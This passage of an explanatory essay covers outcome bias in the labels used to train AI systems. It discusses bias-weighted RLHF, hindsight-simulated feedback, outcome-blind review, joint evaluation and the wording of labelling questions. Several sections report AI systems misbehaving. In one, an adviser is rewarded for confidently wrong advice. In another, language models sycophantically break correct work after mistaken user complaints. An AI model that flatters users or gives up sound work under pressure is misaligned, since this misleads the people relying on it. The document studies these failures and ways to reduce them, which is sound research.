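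Tone had an especially strong effect. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed between 29 and 38 of 100 verdicts by the 2026 models, beyond chance, although the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. A case report written after a death is likely to sound sadder than one written after a recovery, so deleting the last line, which states the outcome, might not remove all of the outcome's effects on the report.

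### Giving less weight to biased verdicts

If both people and models give biased labels, a learner could try to allow for the bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a way to do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and its scores guide further training of the language model.

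The reward model needs an assumption about how people's comparisons depend on what they value. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, a formula for the noisily rational chooser:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values the person places on the two answers, and β is the *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks the answer they value more. If A is worth 2 points more than B, the person prefers A 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

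A learner uses the rule in reverse, to infer values from choices. Suppose it considers A equally likely to be worth 2 points more than B or 2 points less. With β at 1, a single verdict for A makes the first possibility 7.4 times as likely as the second. With β at 0.1, the same verdict makes it only 1.2 times as likely. The learner therefore gives a verdict less weight when β is lower.

Most systems use one β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own. A model judge reads the question, both answers and the human's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. A second formula turns D into β:

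β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a comparison with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. The estimated probability depends on the answer the person chose, not just on the question. An answer that avoids the trap in a tricky question therefore keeps full weight, whereas a method that rejected the whole question would discard it.

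In the terms used for mistake labels, the human who compares the answers is the chooser and the model judge is the observer. D is a mistake label expressed as a probability, and the learner uses it to partly discount the choice rather than drop it.

Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on Malberg and colleagues' dataset, leaving out its questions on stereotypes. For each question, they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. They simulated biased labellers by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the comparisons; no humans compared the answers. They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, and counted how often it gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

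| Biased verdicts per unbiased verdict | Unbiased answers with β fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, a model trained on three biased verdicts for every unbiased one learned to give the biased answer nearly every time. Adjusting β lets the model learn the minority's answer instead, if the flag is good enough. Roughly, one unbiased verdict outweighs three biased ones when each biased verdict counts for less than a third as much, and outweighs five when each counts for less than a fifth as much.

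The gains depended on how well the judge could identify the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-β version. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point.

### When the flag depends on the outcome

Outcome bias is harder to flag than the errors in many of these questions. One of Horter and colleagues' examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That is logically impossible, so a judge can recognise the error from the answer alone. A verdict that a physician made a mistake, however, may be biased or fair. A judge can only tell by working out how good the decision was, in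 which case a model would hardly need the human verdict, or by finding out what the same person would have said after the other outcome.

A model asked to flag biased verdicts may use the outcome as a shortcut if it can't judge the decision itself. Suppose 100 people judge the bypass decision after learning that the patient died. On the 2023 figures, about 21 call it a mistake and 79 do not. If the model takes the death as proof of a mistake, it will flag the 79 as biased. If flagged verdicts then count a tenth as much as the others, the 79 sound verdicts will count as about eight and the 21 unfair ones will outvote them, whereas a simple majority vote would have cleared the physician.

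Horter and colleagues tested the effect of an unreliable judge by adding random noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They calculated that the adjustments to β would still do more good than harm on average. But random noise can't simulate an outcome-biased judge, which would err towards "mistake" after every failure.

As a better safeguard, they tested the judge on 20 examples of each bias with known answers and reversed its scores for any bias where it tended to flag the wrong answer. The same check could expose a flag that depends on how a decision turned out, if someone supplied decisions whose quality can be worked out from the stated odds. Baron and Hershey's choice between two equally good diagnostic tests would qualify. Ordinary life provides few such cases, and a flag that passes the check on medical puzzles could still fail on choices about careers or friendships.

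Giving flagged choices less weight instead of dropping them still leaves most of the error if the flags depend on outcomes. In the earlier example of the sure sum and the even gamble, dropping the choices that observers flagged reduced a true 60% preference for the gamble to 52.5%. Keeping them with a β of 0.1, and using a β of 1 for the rest, gives a best estimate of about 53.5%. A low β treats a suspect verdict as nearly random, but outcome bias has a known direction. A learner could instead include a term for harsher judgment after failure and subtract it, if it could measure the size of that effect.

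### Feedback after seeing the consequences

*RLHS* (2025) reports a benefit from showing simulated outcomes to whoever provides the feedback, although the work discussed above suggests withholding outcomes from them. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, trains AI advisers on feedback from people or models that first see a simulation of what happens to someone who follows the advice. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, these advisers were significantly more useful than those trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

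For example, suppose someone asks an AI adviser which laptop will run a particular program, and the adviser confidently recommends one that won't. If the buyer rates the conversation straight away, the adviser gets a good score for sounding helpful. A week later, the buyer has found that the program won't run and gives a lower rating. The laptop was already unsuitable when the adviser recommended it, so chance played no part in the failure. Baron and Hershey would accept the lower rating as fair, because the outcome reveals something about the advice that the buyer couldn't see at the time.

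Suppose the adviser recommends a train that is late one day in 20 over one that is late one day in five, and the train is late on the day the traveller takes it. A traveller who rates the advice after the journey will mark down good advice. If the traveller already knew both figures, they learn nothing about the recommendation from the delay, and the lower rating is outcome bias.

Whether later feedback helps depends partly on how much of the result was luck and partly on what the evaluator has to judge. People often can't predict how much they'll like something, so their reaction after experiencing it is better evidence of what they value. It is much weaker evidence of whether the choice was sound. The students at Tilburg who disliked an investment until it paid off truthfully reported their pleasure in the money, but the payoff had not improved the investment's odds.

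With Loewenfeld's two lotteries, the same outcomes can support a right or a wrong conclusion, depending on what evaluators report. If they see both results and say which choice was better, they will favour lottery B two times out of three. If they instead say how much each result is worth to them, and value each pound equally, lottery A averages 20 and B averages 19. The learner then correctly concludes from the same draws that A is better, because it applies the odds itself instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement of which choice was better.

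A value learner could divide the work in the same way for the bypass operation. Former patients can report what a year without pain is worth to them, probably more accurately than a man who has never had the operation. The 8% risk of death has to come from records that existed before the decision. The man himself has to tell the learner beforehand how much he dreads dying in surgery. The learner can then calculate whether the operation was a good choice for him without asking anyone to judge it after the outcome is known.

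Simulation has an advantage over waiting for real consequences because it can show an evaluator many possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so that luck averages out. But those probabilities come from the simulator and may be wrong. If it shows a death in 20% of bypass operations when the true rate is 8%, the evaluators' scores will make the operation look worse than it is, even if they accurately report what they value. *RLHS* lists complex, multi-stage processes as needing further work, and the probabilities are hardest to get right there.

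## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy for outcome bias is outcome-blind review, in which observers judge a decision without learning how it turned out. In the paid experiments, it kept luck from affecting the Tilburg students' rewards and made Brownback and Kuhn's principals respond more to effort. Hiding the outcome can therefore make judgments fairer and more informative about the decision.

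Those experimenters had to hide only one fact, but the outcome is harder to remove from a patient's file, because a later note may mention intensive care or refer to the patient in the past tense. If a hospital reviews only operations that went wrong, the reviewers know roughly how each one ended before they open the file. Including successful operations in the review solves that problem. Someone who wants to know whether a radiologist missed a tumour could put the old scan in a batch of ordinary ones and ask a colleague to read them all.

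Language models make similar mistakes when removing a fact from a case. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, let two models send a case to a fresh copy of themselves. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore a person's race and gender, the cases it passed on never mentioned either explicitly, but a third still contained gendered pronouns. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, left gendered pronouns in 78% of its cases.

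Outcome-blind review also deprives reviewers of any relevant information they could get from the outcome. Reviewers could keep this information by giving two verdicts, one from the file alone and another after learning the outcome, with a reason for any change. For example, a reviewer who learns that a patient bled to death might then notice that nobody had ordered a clotting test. The missing test would justify a harsher verdict because it is a fact about the decision, while the death alone would not.

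In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested a related routine on five of Google's Gemini models. Before reading a user's complaint, the model wrote down its main claims about its work, the evidence for each, and how confident it was. The idea comes from Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which recommends recording beliefs before learning an outcome. In one test with software patches, models without the record broke between 9% and 28% of their correct work in response to mistaken complaints, while models with it broke at most 0.23%. Writing the record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit. Telling the models to be more stubborn also prevented these errors, but only by making them reject valid criticism too.

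Kneer and Skoczeń had some participants estimate the probability of harm before they read how the story ended. This only partly reduced the outcome's effect on their later judgments. A project that collects mistake labels should therefore keep observers' first verdicts on record rather than rely on observers to stick to them.

### Judging both endings together

If observers already know the outcome, they can judge it alongside a different one. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, compared this joint evaluation with separate evaluation. In their story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing near a full bath while she answers the phone. She comes back five minutes later and finds him drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. One group of 196 people read about only one of the mothers, and another group of 95 read about both. The table shows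 the effect of the outcome on each judgment as Cohen's *d*, and how many people in the second group rated the mothers equally:

| Judgment of the mother | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Gave both mothers the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong her action was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How permissible her action was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
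| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were not statistically significant in either group. Kneer and Machery got similar results with a toymaker who uses a new paint without testing it for lead. Of 320 people who judged both a lucky and an unlucky toymaker, 89% rated their actions equally wrong, but only 55% gave them equal punishment.

People who see both cases might match their ratings just to look consistent. The punishment ratings are evidence against this being the main explanation. Many people who gave two toymakers the same rating for wrongness must have given them different punishments, so they evidently didn't feel obliged to match every answer. Kneer and Machery also asked 121 other people, without showing them any cases first, a general question about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, when only one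 of them causes harm, by chance. About three quarters agreed that the two should be judged identically. Most people who gave equal ratings were therefore probably applying a principle they already held.

Equal ratings can still be wrong. Everyone who judged both mothers read about the drowning first, so they could have judged Anna too harshly because of it and then given Beth, the lucky mother, the same score. That would extend the bias to Beth instead of removing it. Comparing their ratings with those of people who knew neither ending would show whether this happened.

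Joint evaluation also requires a second case, but a real decision has only one ending. Kneer and Machery asked 140 people to read about a single toymaker and imagine both endings. Most people again judged him the same either way, except on punishment. But the average effects on wrongness, blame and permissibility were of medium size, so a minority must have changed their ratings considerably. A labelling project could easily use this method, but it would have to check how many of its own observers change their ratings this much.

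### Directing attention to the decision

Imagining other ways a case could have ended is a weaker version of joint evaluation, because people consider the alternative without having to judge it. Kneer and Skoczeń found that this also reduced the outcome's effects only somewhat. Having an expert state the odds, as in the strawberry farmer study, worked best of the three remedies they tried.

Weber and colleagues describe a related technique, "consider the opposite", as best practice against hindsight bias. People who use it look for reasons why their first judgment could be wrong before settling on it. The kind of alternative they imagine probably matters. Roese and Vohs warned that thinking about how someone could have avoided a failure can make it look more predictable. An observer of the bypass case should therefore imagine the same operation going well for the same patient, rather than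 a different decision that would have saved him.

Observers can also consider the decision-maker's reasons before they rate the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Sezer and others, which found that drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions reduced outcome bias. A prompt to consider intentions would be easy to add to a labelling form. But journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, a co-author of the 2016 paper, so its finding needs independent support before anyone relies on it. Kneer and Machery cite a 2009 paper which similarly found that outcomes had less influence on people primed to think analytically, but Gino also co-authored that paper.

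### Instructions to ignore the outcome

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but they are hard for observers to use. Wilson and Brekke, cited by Weber and colleagues, argue that people can correct a bias only if they want to, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust for it. A warning may supply the motive and the direction, but it can't supply the size, which depends on what the observer would have thought without knowing the outcome. The judge's warning in the Duluth study made almost no difference.

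Weber and colleagues had more success with the students in their forensic study. Some of the students who read about the later offence were explicitly told to disregard it, because nobody could have known about it at the time of the assessment. Their average rating was 63.9, compared with 78.5 among those who read about the offence without this instruction and 57.4 among those who never read about it. The professionals had shown no significant bias to correct.

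The students' result is promising but imprecise, since only 16 of them received the instruction. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who had never heard of the offence, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 18 points, based on Weber and colleagues' figures, and that is most of the original bias. Compared with students who read about the offence without the instruction, those who received it showed a reduction of about 15 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 27. The instruction probably helped, but much of the bias may have remained.

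The instruction may have worked better than the Duluth warning because it named the one fact to ignore and explained why, just before the students gave their ratings. Weber and colleagues also mention a 2023 study in which specialised training did not reduce hindsight bias in lay adults. They cite evidence that a bias can gradually return after treatment, so even a successful instruction may need repeating for a labeller who judges thousands of choices, rather than one case as the students did.

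Christian and Mazor tested instructions on language models more thoroughly, because they could find out what each model would have decided without the information. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or promote someone. Each case had versions that gave the person's race and gender and one that gave neither. The table shows how far, on average, a model's answers were from its answer to the version without race and gender. The differences are in logits, which measure changes in the natural logarithm of the odds of a "yes". A change of 1.34 logits would turn a 50% chance of a "yes" into 79% or 21%.

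| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy as well, with a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage that some groups had over others, but every one of them moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. An instruction can therefore improve an average while making individual verdicts less reliable, which matters because a value learner uses the individual verdicts.

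Withholding the biasing information worked better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the person's race or gender. The models mostly adopted that answer, and their final answers were closer to the uninformed ones than they were without help. In a second test, about disputes between a user and someone else, the models were more likely to accept a copy's verdict when it favoured the user. A project that uses models as observers would do better to record the uninformed copy's verdict directly than to let an informed model overrule it.

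Christian and Mazor did not test outcomes, and the two models they tested are older than the ones in Jhang's hindsight test, which tended to overcorrect. Newer models may be better at following instructions to ignore information. Even so, leaving the outcome out of the request takes little more effort than telling a model to ignore it.

### Wording the question

The wording of a labelling question can also change the verdict. In Kneer and Machery's experiments, outcomes affected judgments of punishment most and permissibility least. Ratings of responsibility may even move in the opposite direction. In the 2023 bypass study by Aiyer and colleagues, people held the chooser more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale), so a label based on "responsibility" would mix credit with blame.

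A project should therefore ask separately about soundness, competence and blame. For the bypass patient, the question about soundness might be, "Given what he wanted and the risks he had been told about, was having the operation a reasonable choice?" A value learner needs this answer to tell mistakes from preferences, while the other two answers are mainly useful for other purposes.

Asking about wrongness and punishment separately does not remove the bias, however. In one of Kneer and Machery's experiments with the bath story, each person answered all four questions, and the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness was 0.44. In another, people answered either the wrongness question or the punishment question before any others, and the effect on wrongness was 0.52. The difference is small, so it is little evidence that people judge wrongness much more fairly when they can express their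 wish to punish in another answer.

Another approach is to ask only for facts and work out the verdict from them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* describes experiments by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues that show a problem with this. Some participants marked whether dogs were large, poorly groomed or aggressive. Others judged whether the dogs broke a rule about which dogs were fit to live in an apartment. The first group was more likely to mark a feature that would break the rule than the second was to say that a dog broke it. The difference remained when the first group learned more about the setting, and machine-learning models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations.

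A project could make the same error with surgery if it asked observers whether the risk of death was above 5% and whether a safer option existed, then counted every operation with two "yes" answers as a mistake. The bypass operation would be counted as a mistake, although most people approve of it. Asking observers directly whether the choice was sound avoids this problem, but outcome bias distorts their answers. One compromise is to take the facts from records made before the outcome and ask observers whether the choice was sound given those facts.

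### Collecting the labels

The best time to collect those facts is when the person makes the choice. A short record would give the odds as the chooser understands them, the chooser's aims and the reasons for the choice, so observers would have less to guess. The record would be imperfect evidence, because a physician who expects a review may write it to defend the choice in advance. Few people would fill in a form for every ordinary choice, so a project would probably have to collect records for a sample. It should select the sample before anyone knows the outcomes, or else sample good and bad outcomes at known rates and weight them accordingly.

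Where possible, observers should then judge the decision without being told the outcome. To measure how much the outcome would influence them, the project can randomly assign other observers to be told of a good or a bad one. If 200 people judge the bypass decision with each outcome, and the true rates of "mistake" verdicts match the estimates from the 2023 ratings (21% after a failure and 0.2% after a success), the project will usually measure the difference between the rates to within about six percentage points.

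The gap may sometimes include reasonable inference as well as bias, because observers who think the ending is real can use it to fill in what the file leaves out. Telling them that some endings are invented removes that justification and avoids deceiving them about a real physician. But it may make them pay less attention to the ending than they normally would, so the measured gap could be smaller than the bias in ordinary labels.

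### A worked correction

The random endings also suggest a simple correction. If observers label a decision a mistake at rate g after a good ending and b after a bad one, the project can replace their individual verdicts with the average:

corrected rate = ½ × g + ½ × b

For the bypass operation, this gives ½ × 0.2% + ½ × 21%, or about 10.6%. The rate is now the same for every patient who made this decision, whether he lived or died, so a learner would no longer treat the unlucky patients as less rational than the lucky ones.

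Weighting the two endings equally gives 10.6%, but that doesn't show that 10.6% is the right rate. If only failure distorts people's judgments, the right rate is 0.2%, and if only success does, it is 21%. Equal weights also overrepresent failures, which occur in only 8% of operations. Weighting the endings by their real odds gives 0.92 × 0.2% + 0.08 × 21%, or about 1.9%, but ordinary biased labels would produce the same rate over many operations.

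The correction can also leave an inferred preference exactly as wrong as before. In the earlier example of the even gamble and the sure sum, observers labelled 50% of the lost gambles and 10% of the won ones as mistakes. Averaging the two gives a rate of 30% for every gamble, which produces the same 180 labels as before:

| What observers learn | Labels on 600 gambles | Labels on 400 sure choices | Inferred preference for the gamble if the learner drops labelled choices | If it reverses them |
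|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real ending | 180 | 20 | 52.5% | 44% |
| A random ending, then averaged | 180 | 20 | 52.5% | 44% |
| No ending | 60 | 20 | 58.7% | 56% |

The last row shows the inferred preference if we assume that observers who don't know the result label 10% of gambles as mistakes. It is the only row in which the inferred preference comes close to the true 60%. Averaging spreads the penalty for losing evenly over all the gambles, but the sure option can't lose and so gets no penalty, which means the gamble still looks worse than it should. A project therefore needs some verdicts from observers who don't know the result, even if it can get them for only a sample of decisions.

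Averaging ratings across endings or hiding the ending does not remove errors unrelated to outcomes. On average across the two endings, Baron and Hershey's subjects still rated ordering the useless X-ray about 19 points higher than skipping it.
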